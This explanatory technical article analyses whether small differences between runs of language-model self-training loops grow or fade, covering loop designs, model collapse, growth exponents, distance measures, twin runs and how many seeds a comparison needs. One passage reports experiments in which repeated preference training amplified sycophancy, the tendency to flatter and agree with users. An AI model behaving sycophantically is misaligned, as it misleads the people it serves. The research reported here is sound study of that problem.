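# How small differences grow or fade across repeated rounds of self-training

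## The self-training loop and where small differences enter

Self-training means training a language model on text that the model wrote itself. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that store what it has learned. In a self-training loop, a model generates text, a rule selects some of it, and developers train a model on the selection. That model then generates the text for the next round. Many papers call a round a generation, an iteration or a cycle. Each round of training consists of many steps, and each step updates the weights once.

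Developers build such loops mainly because good human data are running short. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* that expert-written examples are expensive and hard to scale, and that once a model nears human level in a field, human feedback may contain too little information to improve it further. A loop can also arise unintentionally when new models train on web pages that older models wrote.

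Two runs of a self-training loop are rarely identical. One may start with a couple of extra examples, use another random seed, or run on a different number of graphics processors. After one round, the models may differ only slightly. But the second round trains on what the first one produced, and ten rounds later the two models could be nearly the same again or have little in common. Most evidence on which of these happens comes from small models and few rounds.

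### One round

The loop in *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) starts from StableLM-2-1.6B, a model with 1.6 billion weights. Each round begins with 4,200 prompts, each the first 8 to 16 words of a Wikipedia paragraph. The model continues each prompt by up to 128 tokens, and a quality filter keeps 2,100 of the continuations. Liu and Han then fine-tune a copy of the original model on those texts. Fine-tuning is further training after pretraining, the long first phase on a huge corpus. The fine-tuned model writes the continuations for the next round.

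Generating text involves chance. For each position in the text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token. The sampling temperature τ controls how random the draw is. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/τ). Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that a temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution and one above 1 flattens it. If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1, they have about 69% and 31% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In a self-training loop, a low temperature also removes rare phrasings from the text on which the next model trains.

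Researchers often use perplexity to check how well a model predicts a fixed text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each token. A perplexity of 34 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it had to choose among 34 equally likely tokens. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model, on real Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity from 115 to an average of 34.

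### What passes from one round to the next

Liu and Han's loop is a restarting loop, in which every round trains a fresh copy of the base model, so only text carries over from one round to the next. In a continuing loop, each round trains the previous round's model further, so the weights carry over too. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, restart to see the effect of the data without any drift in the weights. The method in *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) continues, carrying over both a student model and a teacher model that averages the student over many training steps. Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Better, Faster*, restart when they fine-tune on correct solutions, because continued fine-tuning would overfit, but continue when they train on preferences.

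This choice matters a good deal for small differences. Suppose the two models produced by round one differ in a single weight. In a restarting loop, that difference survives only if it changes the selected text. If both models write the same 2,100 passages, the difference disappears. A continuing loop passes on the altered weight even when the texts are identical, so a difference can persist through either the weights or the selected text.

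Some experimental evidence supports expecting more growth in continuing loops. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models a trait such as superstitious optimism and then trained them repeatedly on preferences for their own outputs. When the weights carried over, the trait often grew from round to round. When each round restarted from the initial model, the trait grew in only one configuration, and it stopped growing there after the second round. However, the study measured the strength of a trait and did not measure the distance between two nearly identical runs.

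The other design choice concerns old data. A loop can replace its training text with newly generated text in every round. It can accumulate, adding the new text to everything gathered so far. Or it can mix some human-written text into each round's training set. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) sets the three designs side by side. Shumailov and colleagues write a general version as

p(next) = α·p(model) + β·p(previous) + γ·p(original),

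where p(model) is the distribution of text from the newest model, p(previous) that of the last round's data and p(original) that of the human data. The three shares add up to one. With α = 1 the loop replaces everything, and with γ above zero some human data return every round.

Most research on this choice concerns model collapse, the loss of quality or diversity in models trained repeatedly on model-generated data. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish an early form, in which the model loses the rare parts of the original distribution, from a late form, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original and often varies much less. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They also object that many well-known results assume developers discard all earlier data each round, which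 they consider unrealistic for models trained on the web.

The outcome depends heavily on whether each round's generated data replaces the earlier data or is added to it. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained a sequence of small language models on children's stories, each from new random weights. With replacement, the error on held-out stories rose over the rounds, and faster at temperature 0.3 than at 1.0. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. In *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) used a 10.6-million-parameter model that writes logical expressions. Under full replacement, its outputs shrank to a single expression by round 39. With a growing pool that received one part of fresh real data for every nine parts of generated data, diversity still fell, but much more slowly. The two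 findings are compatible, since a model can keep predicting human text well while its own samples become more alike.

Accumulation also dilutes a small difference, because an odd batch of text stays in the pool but makes up a smaller share of it each round. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' set-up, each round adds as much text as the original corpus held, so after nine rounds the text from any single round makes up a tenth of the pool.

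### Four kinds of loop

In recursive training on raw outputs, a model trains on text its predecessor generated, with little or no selection. Researchers who work on model collapse mostly study this setup, as a simplified version of what happens when the web fills up with generated text.

Instruction-pool growth starts with a small set of tasks, and the model adds new tasks and answers to it. Self-Instruct is the best-known method. *Learn Less, Evolve More* (2026) uses a closely related loop that trains on the starting set plus everything selected in any round so far, but an external generator writes the candidates.

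In expert iteration, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, then trains on the successful attempts. In preliminary experiments by Zhong and colleagues, the model writes ten solutions to each medical exam question and trains on the correct ones along with a fixed set of 1,000 worked examples.

Repeated preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Each round makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. After each round, the newest model generates answers for new pairs.

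The usual method for this last kind is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For any answer, let r be the logarithm of a ratio: the answer's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under a fixed reference model. DPO adjusts the weights to reduce

−log σ(β·(r(preferred) − r(rejected))),

where σ squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability towards the preferred answer, relative to the reference, and the constant β controls how strongly training penalises departures from the reference. Where the pairs come from makes a large difference. Zhong and colleagues pair a correct solution with a randomly chosen wrong one. Roe and colleagues take the preferred answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the initial model, so every round pushes in the same direction, away from the start.

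### Where a small difference can enter

Small differences can first enter through the starting examples, since a developer may add two, drop one or reword a few. They can also enter through the sampling seed, the number that initialises the random draws during generation. Liu and Han compared two runs that differ in one line of code. One run used the same seed for every prompt in every round, and the share of four-word sequences that were unique in its output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 within three rounds. The other run also used one seed for all prompts but changed it each round, and the share ended at 0.95.

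Small differences can also enter through the filter threshold. Guo and colleagues generate 50,000 passages a round and, in one version of their loop, keep the 70% with the highest quality scores. Keeping 71% would add 500 passages that scored just below the original cutoff.

Training has two more sources of randomness, the initial weights and the order of the examples. A loop that fine-tunes an existing model can still have random initial weights, because a common shortcut leaves the model unchanged and trains a small add-on that starts from random values. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) summarises fine-tuning experiments with the language model BERT in which both sources contributed to the variation in results. For training from scratch, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the final loss across five models had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only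 the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Five models give a rough estimate, but either source alone seems to produce nearly the full spread. Much smaller changes may be enough, since Summers and Dinneen, cited in *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), found that changing a single bit in the initial weights led to vastly different final models.

The last entry point is floating-point arithmetic, which is the hardest to control. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c) in the last digit, and the number of processors or the number of prompts in a batch can change the order of addition. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models with greedy decoding, which involves no random draws, under twelve combinations of hardware and batch size. In a common 16-bit number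 format, one reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. On a different mathematics benchmark it was about one point, and with 32-bit arithmetic the variation almost disappeared. Answers diverge when rounding changes which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run, while "have" led by a hundredth of a percentage point in another, and the rest of the two answers differed. In a self-training loop, both answers could become training data. Liu and Han's loop is not exactly repeatable either. Reruns with the same seed changed their diversity measure by up to 0.017, and two computing clusters differed by up to 0.07.

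Some of these differences enter the loop once, and others return every round. Altering one weight in the first round's model is a one-off perturbation, and any later growth or fading comes from the loop itself. Slightly lowering the filter threshold is a repeated perturbation because it affects every round. The same change can be either kind, depending on the loop. Roe and colleagues use their starting examples only to train the first model, so two extra examples would be a one-off perturbation. Zhong and colleagues include theirs in every round of fine-tuning, so the same two examples would be a repeated one. Likewise, an altered weight in the base model returns every round if each round restarts from that model, but enters only once if each round continues from the previous round's model. The effect of a repeated perturbation, such as Liu and Han's fixed seed, can easily be mistaken for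 the loop amplifying a one-off difference.

### Shrinking, wandering and growing

A small difference between two runs can shrink, grow exponentially, or drift randomly. If each round multiplies the gap by 0.7, less than 3% of it remains after ten rounds. If each round multiplies it by 1.5, the gap is 58 times as large after ten rounds. The growth exponent, which is the average logarithmic growth per round, is negative in the first case and positive in the second. Between these cases, each round may add a random change that doesn't depend on the existing gap. The typical gap then grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so it takes a hundred rounds to reach ten times the size of one change.

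Guo and colleagues found that a sizable initial difference shrank over repeated rounds. They started one set of runs from natural text and the other from extremely regular artificial text. The two corpora scored 0.41 and 0.52 on a measure of how systematically sentence form follows meaning. After ten rounds without a filter, the runs scored 0.31 and 0.33. Models with similar scores on this one measure may still write quite different things.

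*RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates wandering with a die. If someone rolls a fair die ten times without getting a 2, then reweights the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Someone else who starts with the same die may lose the 5 instead. The two dice started out identical, so chance made them differ, not the magnification of an initial difference. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly treats recursive training as a random walk of the model's parameters.

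A trait can become stronger every round in two runs even as the gap between them closes, as happens when both end at the same extreme. Showing that a loop amplifies a difference therefore requires twin runs, which differ in one named respect and share all other random draws. It also requires replica runs, which repeat the same recipe with independent seeds, because their spread shows how much variation is due to chance, and any effect has to exceed that.

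Researchers often skip repeat runs of the same recipe. In the project behind *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers had been comparing one run of recipe A with one run of recipe B, tacitly assuming that a second run of A would score the same. When they varied only the seed, the variation from training was roughly twice as large as the error bar that people usually quote.

If a loop adds to such accidents, a single run is weak evidence of what the recipe will produce next time. In one of Roe and colleagues' loops, superstitious optimism grew when they started with 24 examples and faded almost to nothing when they started with 26. The two extra examples may not explain the difference, because chance later in the loop can also affect whether the trait grows. When they took a case in which it had grown, kept the first model and all the settings, and changed only the later random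 seeds, none of ten new runs repeated the growth. In the same test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user, five of ten runs repeated it, so a developer who tried that recipe once would have had about an even chance of concluding that it was harmless.

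## Measuring how far two runs move apart

### A round as a map

In mathematics, a map is a rule that turns the current state of a system into its next state. One round of a self-training loop is such a rule:

s(g+1) = F(s(g), ξ(g)).

The state s(g) is everything that carries over from round g to the next. The symbol ξ(g) stands for the round's random draws, including the sampled tokens, the order of the training examples and the rounding in the hardware. The fixed parts of the recipe, such as the prompts and the filter, are part of F.

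In a restarting loop, the state is the selected text, plus any older text the loop accumulates. In a continuing loop, the state includes the weights. Adam, the most common method for updating weights, keeps running averages of past gradients, which are the directions in which small changes to the weights affect the error most. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, point out that two models with identical weights take different next steps if these averages differ. The state of a continuing loop therefore also includes these averages if the loop saves them between rounds.

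F combines two quite different processes, generation and training. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes training as a map that updates the weights and generation as a map that adds one token at a time to a text. A small difference can grow during generation, because one changed token affects everything written after it, and it can grow again during the training that follows.

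### The growth exponent

Suppose twin runs start a distance d₀ apart and are a distance d(G) apart after G rounds. The growth exponent is

λ = (1/G) · ln(d(G)/d₀).

If the distance between two runs grows from 0.001 to 0.008 in three rounds, it has grown by a factor of 8. The growth rate is ln(8)/3, or about 0.69 per round, which means the distance doubles every round. At that rate, it reaches 0.1 after ln(100)/0.69, or about 6.6 rounds from the start.

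If 0.1 is also the typical distance between replica runs, the growth has to stop at about 0.1, because the twins are then as different as two unrelated runs of the same recipe. The replica distance can change from round to round, so the ceiling for twins in round seven is the distance between replicas in round seven.

Danovski, Soriano and Lacasa (2024), in *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training*, account for this ceiling in how they define their exponent. They trained a tiny network, with 83 adjustable numbers, to distinguish three species of iris, and repeated the training from slightly altered starting weights. To calculate the exponent, they take the logarithm of the ratio of the average final distance to the average initial distance, then divide it by the saturation time, the number of steps after which the distance stops growing. They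 find this time by looking at the curve, or by trying several windows and keeping the one that an exponential fits best.

Averaging the distances before taking the logarithm can change the sign of the exponent. If nine of ten perturbed copies end up half as far from the original as they began and the tenth ends up a hundred times as far, the average distance grows about tenfold, so the exponent is positive. Taking the logarithm for each copy first and then averaging gives a slightly negative exponent. Both results are correct, but the first is dominated by the rare copy that moves far away, while the second reflects what usually happens. A developer worried about an occasional bad run needs to see both, or preferably the ten separate values.

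The textbook version of this quantity, the Lyapunov exponent, describes an infinitely small difference followed for an infinitely long time. A self-training experiment has a measurable starting difference and perhaps five or ten rounds, so it can only give a finite-time exponent, whose value depends on which rounds are measured. If the distance between twin runs starts at 0.001, doubles every round until it reaches 0.1, and then stays there, measuring over twenty rounds gives ln(100)/20, or 0.23 per round, which is about a third of the 0.69 per round at which they separated before levelling off.

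The measurement window can also be too short. Suppose two numbers describe the state of a loop. Each round halves the difference between runs in both numbers, then adds ten times the second number's previous difference to the first. If the runs start with a difference of 1 in the second number only, the first number differs by 10 after one round, 7.5 after three, and 0.2 after ten. The exponent is about 0.67 measured over three rounds and about −0.16 over ten. This loop eventually erases every small difference, but an experiment that stopped at about round three, as many self-training experiments do, would show rapid growth.

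The direction of the starting difference matters. In the same example, a difference in only the first number would have shrunk from the beginning. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) studies networks that solve puzzles by applying the same computation repeatedly. At each point, it separately measures how much a small change grows along the model's current path and how much it grows in the fastest-growing direction. A random change to a model with a billion weights will rarely point exactly in that direction. Two extra training examples change the weights in a non-random way, so an exponent measured with random changes may not apply to their effect.

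Repeating the experiment with a starting difference ten times smaller tests whether the twins are still in the phase where growth is proportional to the difference. If the final distance also becomes ten times smaller, the exponent is meaningful. In the pretraining runs of Liu and colleagues, one of the measured distances barely changed when the initial change was made a hundred times larger, which they take as a sign that the distance had reached its ceiling.

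### Four ways to measure distance

The most direct measure compares the weights. Liu and colleagues compute a relative distance by dividing the size of the difference between two sets of weights by the size of the weights. This works even for differences far too small to affect any output. But the distance can be large even when two runs behave identically, because swapping two neurons within a layer, along with all their connections, changes many weights but no outputs. If the state also includes the optimizer's averages, a single distance over the whole state mixes quantities with different units, and multiplying the loss by a constant would change the result.

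A second measure compares the probabilities that the two models give to the next token. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. If one model gives token v the probability p(v) and the other gives it q(v), then

KL = Σ p(v) · ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the models agree exactly. Researchers average it over many positions in a fixed set of texts. It also works for models of different design, and *Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2025) examines a cheap way to estimate it from the log-probabilities that each model gives to the same texts.

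For small differences between two models, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. Liu and colleagues show this by expanding it around the point where the models agree and finding that the leading term is quadratic in the difference between their scores. Doubling that difference makes the KL divergence about four times as large, so a loop with a growth exponent of 0.69 in the scores has an exponent of about 1.39 in KL divergence. Taking the square root of the KL divergence before calculating its exponent makes the two exponents comparable.

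A distance averaged over all tokens could stay flat while two runs of a self-training loop drift apart on rare words, which model collapse removes first. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between models whose training differed only in the random seed. The models converged sharply early in training and then diverged sharply. The larger models then slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. The models' predictions converged sooner and more reliably on frequent words and function words such as "the" than on rare words and content words.

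The third measure is the share of positions at which the two models rank different tokens first. It relates more directly to greedy decoding, but it depends heavily on near-ties. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and one model gives them 51% and 49% while the other gives them 49% and 51%. Their top choices differ, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If one model instead gives 90% and 10% and the other 60% and 40%, their top choices are the same, although the KL divergence is 0.23, nearly three hundred times as large. Liu and colleagues give the general rule that the top choice stays the same as long as no token's score moves by more than half the gap between the two leading scores.

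This measure also misses small differences at first, because each top choice either changes or doesn't. With 200 test positions, the smallest difference it can detect is half a percentage point. If no top choice has changed yet, the growth exponent can't be calculated, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. Comparing whole answers makes small changes easier to detect, since one changed token can alter the rest of an answer. After 1,000 further training steps, an average perturbation in Liu and colleagues' study had changed 2.3% of top choices and more than a third of complete greedy answers in a version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model OLMo.

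The last option is to score behaviour on fixed prompts, for example by measuring accuracy on a test or the strength of a trait. These scores matter most to developers, but an average over prompts can hide differences that counting changed answers would reveal. In Liu and colleagues' smaller model, one tiny change to the weights altered 28 of 200 answers on a test of physical common sense, while accuracy stayed at 56.0%.

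Two runs may move closer together by one measure and farther apart by another. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, the relative distance in weights fell from 0.00022 to 0.00004, while the KL divergence rose from 0.00065 to 0.0010 and the share of identical generations fell from 59% to 40%. An exponent computed from the weights would be negative, and one computed from the outputs would be positive.

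Comparing outputs seems to be the better default for self-training loops, since a restarting loop passes on only text. The prompts need to stay the same in every round and for both twins. If the experimenter compares only the text each loop generates for its own training, a change in the filter will look like a change in the model. Weight distances are still useful in continuing loops, where they can show a difference several rounds before any output changes.

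### Amplification and fresh noise

A very simple model helps separate what a loop amplifies from what it adds. Let d be the signed gap between two runs in some quantity, such as the average score for a trait. After one more round the gap is

d′ = a·d + noise.

The multiplier a describes what a round does to the existing gap, and its logarithm is the growth exponent of the noiseless loop. The noise has mean zero and standard deviation σ, and it is independent from round to round. If V is the variance of the gap, then squaring and averaging gives V′ = a²V + σ². Starting from a fixed gap and repeating this G times gives

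V(G) = σ²·(1 − a^(2G))/(1 − a²)

when a is not 1, and V(G) = G·σ² when it is. With a below 1, the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − a²). With a equal to 1, it grows in proportion to the number of rounds. With a above 1, it grows exponentially, even if the two runs began in exactly the same state, because the loop magnifies the noise from the early rounds.

*Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics* (2026) uses the same three cases for models that simulate physical systems by feeding their own predictions back in. When the multiplier is exactly 1, an existing error stays the same size, so any further separation has to come from new errors.

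The model also covers repeated perturbations. If a slightly different filter pushes the gap by the same amount c every round, the pushes add up to c·(1 + a + a² + …). After ten rounds the three multipliers give very different results:

| Multiplier a | A gap of 1 at the start becomes | A push of 1 every round adds up to | Noise with σ = 1 every round gives a standard deviation of |
|---|---|---|---|
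| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 1.5 | 58 | 113 | 52 |

In the top row, the loop erases almost all of the one-off difference, but the repeated push leaves a lasting gap more than three times the size of the push, because the filter keeps putting back what the loop removes. Liu and colleagues make the same separation for training steps, using one term for the initial difference carried forward and a sum for everything that enters later.

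Noise can also look like amplification. A loop with a = 1 doesn't amplify differences. If its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 per round and two runs start 0.001 apart, the typical gap after three rounds is about 0.017. All of that growth comes from fresh noise, but the formula for the growth exponent gives 0.95 per round, as if the loop multiplied differences by 2.6 every round.

Replica runs alone cannot easily rule this out. In the bottom row of the table, replicas end up with a standard deviation of 52, but a loop with a = 1 and noise of σ = 16 would produce the same spread after ten rounds. Looking at the whole history helps, because after the first round the amplifying loop has a spread of only 1 and the other has 16. However, estimating a spread accurately takes many runs, so the two histories would be hard to tell apart with three or four replicas.

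No real loop follows this equation for long, because scores have upper and lower limits and the multiplier a may vary with the loop's state. Near a tipping point, a small gap between runs can grow, while further away on either side it shrinks. So the multiplier is best understood as a property of a recipe at a particular state.

### Twin runs and common random numbers

Twin runs get around the problem of fresh noise by giving both runs the same noise. If the random draws push both runs equally, the pushes cancel in the gap and only d′ = a·d remains. Specialists in simulation call this method common random numbers. Liu and Han, who cite work by Glasserman and Yao from 1992, describe its purpose as reducing the variance of a comparison between two systems. The gain follows from a standard identity. For two results X and Y,

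Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2·Cov(X, Y).

With independent draws, the covariance of X and Y is zero, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. With shared draws, X and Y tend to rise and fall together, and subtracting twice their covariance removes much of that variance.

Sharing draws works surprisingly well for generated text. The program that Liu and Han use draws a random number for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the largest ratio of probability to random number. If two models are choosing between two tokens, and one model gives the first token a probability of 50.5% while the other gives it 49.5%, they choose different tokens about half the time when each has its own random numbers. When they share the same numbers, they differ only 1% of the time. Two nearly identical models will then write mostly the same text, and any differences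 between the texts come from differences between the models.

The random draws have to match between the twins without repeating within either run. Both twins can use the same list of seeds, with a separate seed for each request that changes every round, which is one of Liu and Han's rules. One fixed seed for all prompts in every round would also make the draws match, but Liu and Han's loop lost its diversity in that setting.

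Tying each random draw to the passage itself, instead of to its position in the list, also keeps the twins aligned. Otherwise, if the filter drops one passage from one twin and the training program numbers and shuffles the rest, every later passage may land in a different batch. In Liu and colleagues' pretraining runs, a different batch order separated the updates by 1.43 on their relative scale after 200 steps, compared with about 0.5 for a tiny change to the weights.

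Even then the noise doesn't cancel completely, because rounding can differ between two executions of the same program. An experimenter can measure this remaining noise by repeating the first run with everything under their control unchanged and comparing the two results. Liu and Han treat any difference smaller than their rerun noise as meaningless, and they compare runs from the same computing cluster unless they say otherwise.

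One pair of twins gives the exponent for one sequence of draws, and another sequence can give a different value. When Liu and colleagues repeated their local sensitivity measurement, changing the batch of training text affected the result more than changing the random direction of the perturbation. A usable experiment therefore needs several pairs of twins, with a different sequence of draws shared within each pair. It also needs replicas to show where growth must end.

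### The noise floor

The noise floor is the spread among replica runs, and a difference between two recipes has to exceed it to be meaningful. Most of what researchers know about the size of the noise floor comes from ordinary fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training reinforces those that earn a high reward.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and trained the same configuration with three seeds. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, with a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. The test had only 1,000 questions, which gave a sampling error of about ±3.4 points. A longer test would reduce that error but not the larger variation from training.

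This control required one additional training run and overturned five conclusions the researchers had already written down. For example, they had expected that choosing the best-structured reasoning examples would beat a random selection by more than two points, but the scores were 69.5 and 69.0. One effect, a 6.9-point difference between two training recipes, held up because they had estimated it from 15 separately trained models.

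The noise floor differs widely between measures. Across the same three seeds, the median length of the models' reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words, and virtually all of that reasoning was in Greek, but the share of answers that ignored the requested format was 10%, 41% and 3%. The stable length is more convincing than the stable language, because the language measure was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. A steady measure like length may be more useful than accuracy for detecting early divergence between two loops, provided it responds to the difference between them at all.

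### How many seeds a comparison needs

Suppose a researcher compares two recipes and runs each n times. Let s be the standard deviation from seed to seed. The average of n runs has variance s²/n, so the difference between the two averages has variance 2s²/n and a standard error of s·√(2/n). The usual 5% test recognises a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To pass that test with a probability of 80%, the true difference Δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. Setting Δ = (1.96 + 0.84)·s·√(2/n) and solving for n gives

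n = 2·s²·(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ².

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a book based on experiments with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) puts the seed-to-seed standard deviation in accuracy at about five percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a true gain of five points takes 16 seeds per recipe, a gain of three points takes 44, and a gain of two points takes about 99. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, so small improvements from one or three seeds are hard to trust. Verma applied this standard to the book's own earlier results and withdrew a claim, based on one seed, that storing the weights in a 4-bit format did not reduce quality.

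The formula should use only the spread between independent runs. Verma warns against substituting the variation between successive checkpoints of one run, or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions. Both are easier to obtain, but neither measures how much the result would change if someone ran the recipe again.

The spread between runs is often poorly known. In the Greek study, the formula with a stricter requirement of 90% power gives about 11 seeds per recipe for the largest effect, 6.3 points. But three runs are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7 points, which puts the number of seeds anywhere from 3 to about 400. The variation also looks more like an occasional failure than symmetrical noise, since two of the three runs scored about 76 and one fell well below. If one run in three fails this way, a researcher needs enough runs to see the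 failures, and comparing averages may be the wrong approach.

Pairing can reduce the number. Suppose each run of recipe A shares its draws with one run of recipe B, and the results within a pair have a correlation of ρ. The difference within a pair then has variance 2s²(1 − ρ), so the required number of pairs is

n = 2·s²·(1 − ρ)·(1.96 + 0.84)²/Δ².

Verma's 99 seeds for a two-point gain become 50 pairs if the correlation is 0.5 and 10 pairs if it is 0.9. When the formula gives only a handful of pairs, that number is too low, because the researcher has to estimate the variance from very few differences. Two recipes given the same seed also won't necessarily produce correlated results. If a data order causes a failure under recipe A but not under recipe B, sharing that order doesn't make the comparison more precise.

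The benefit of pairing can also fade over the rounds, because shared draws help only while the twins respond to them in similar ways. If the loop amplifies differences, the correlation within each pair will probably fall from round to round. Once the twins are as far apart as replicas, pairing has little advantage over two separate runs. Pairing therefore works best for measuring early growth and is less useful for finding out which recipe is better after ten rounds.

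Pairing also works on individual test questions. Verma discusses a trained model that scored 90.5% on 200 questions while its base model scored 89.5%. If each model had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be about three points. When both answer the same questions, a paired test uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. This one-point lead could mean that the trained model got three of four such questions right, or 21 of 40, and either result is weak evidence that it is better.

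The other way to use fewer runs is to reduce the variation between them. In one of Verma's comparisons, the seed-to-seed standard deviation was about a third as large for models with 4-bit weights as for those with 16-bit weights. The number of seeds required depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it dropped from 56 to about 7.

Replicating a self-training experiment takes a lot of computation because each replica is a complete loop. Running 99 seeds for each of two recipes over ten rounds means 1,980 rounds of generating, selecting and training. The variation between seeds may also grow with each round. If each round adds independent noise with a standard deviation of five points and doesn't amplify the noise from earlier rounds, the variance after ten rounds is ten times the variance after one. Detecting a five-point difference would then take 157 loops per recipe instead of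 16.

### Has anyone measured the exponent from round to round?

Searches of preprints and the web in early December 2026 found no study that measured a growth exponent from round to round in a language model's self-training loop. A handful of searches can miss a paper, but if such a measurement exists, it is not well known. Researchers have measured exponents in several related systems, so a lack of tools doesn't explain the gap.

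Danovski and colleagues, and others after them, follow small differences from one training step to the next within a single training run. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* examines models that pass their internal state through the same layers many times before producing an answer. *Critical dynamics governs deep learning* (2025) comes closer to self-training. It combines Lyapunov exponents with a real retraining loop, in which a small image model was trained for 40 generations, each time on images the previous generation had produced. But its exponent describes how the network transforms its input into its output, and doesn't compare two loops that started slightly apart.

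Algorithmic stability is a measure of how much a trained model can change when someone alters a single training example. *A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) extends it to self-training loops by defining "recursive stability" for models that train on a mixture of real data and their predecessors' output. Recursive stability is related to the growth exponent, but the paper uses it as a condition for a proof and does not measure it.

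The nearest thing to an actual number comes from Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*. Diffusion models produce images by starting from random noise and removing it gradually. In practice the process stops slightly early, at a time t₀, and a trace of noise remains. In the loop that Khelifa and colleagues analyse, a share α of each round's training data is real and the rest comes from the previous model. They prove that, with perfect learning, the distance to a single final distribution shrinks every round by at least the factor

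κ = √(1 − α) · e^(−t₀/2).

The distance between two runs measures how far probability has to move to turn one run's distribution into the other's. With 10% real data and t₀ = 0.1, κ is about 0.90, so the growth exponent is −0.10 or lower. Two such loops that start from different models therefore converge to the same result. Both use the same real data, so only the remaining 90% can differ, and the leftover noise reduces that difference a little more each round.

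How fast a difference shrinks also depends on its direction. Khelifa and colleagues split a distribution into components, from coarse features such as its average to increasingly fine detail. Their formulas imply that each round multiplies a difference in the component of order n by (1 − α)·e^(−n·t₀/2). In the same example, this factor is 0.86 for the coarsest component and 0.55 for the tenth, so fine differences disappear much faster than coarse ones. When they allow for imperfect learning, the loop stays within a fixed distance of the final distribution instead of settling exactly on it, much as the gap in the simple model levels off when a is below 1.

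Khelifa and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and small photographs. Their loop doesn't filter its outputs or sample text, where one changed token can alter everything that follows. A language-model loop does both, and either could push the multiplier above 1.

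## When repeated retraining pulls runs together and when it lets them drift

Most model-collapse theory measures how far a single run moves from the original data, but the same mathematics also gives the distance between two runs. Whether two runs converge or drift apart depends most on whether the loop keeps receiving outside input. The simplest case to start with is a loop that receives none.

### A loop that only resamples

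Suppose a model has only one parameter, the probability p of writing "while" instead of "whilst". It writes n sentences, and the next model's p is the share of those sentences that contain "while". That model then writes n sentences, and the process repeats. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) analyse this loop and several others in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*.

The value of p wanders without bias, because the expected share in the next round equals the current p. The mixture of spellings thins out all the same. If p′ is the next value, the average of p′² is p² plus the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n, so

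E[p′(1 − p′)] = p − p² − p(1 − p)/n = p(1 − p)·(1 − 1/n).

The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50% and zero when only one spelling is left. With n = 100, it shrinks by an average of 1% a round and halves in about 69 rounds. A spelling that is missing from one batch never returns, so p stays at 0 or 1 once it gets there, and every run eventually reaches one or the other. Suresh and colleagues plot 25 runs that start at 0.2 with 100 samples a round, and each one goes to 0 or 1. Because the average of p across runs stays constant, the chance of ending at 1 equals the starting value.

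If one run starts at 0.50 and another at 0.51, and their draws are independent, they end at opposite extremes with probability 0.50 × 0.49 + 0.50 × 0.51, which is 50%. Two runs that both start at 0.50 also end at opposite extremes half the time, so the initial difference doesn't make this outcome more likely.

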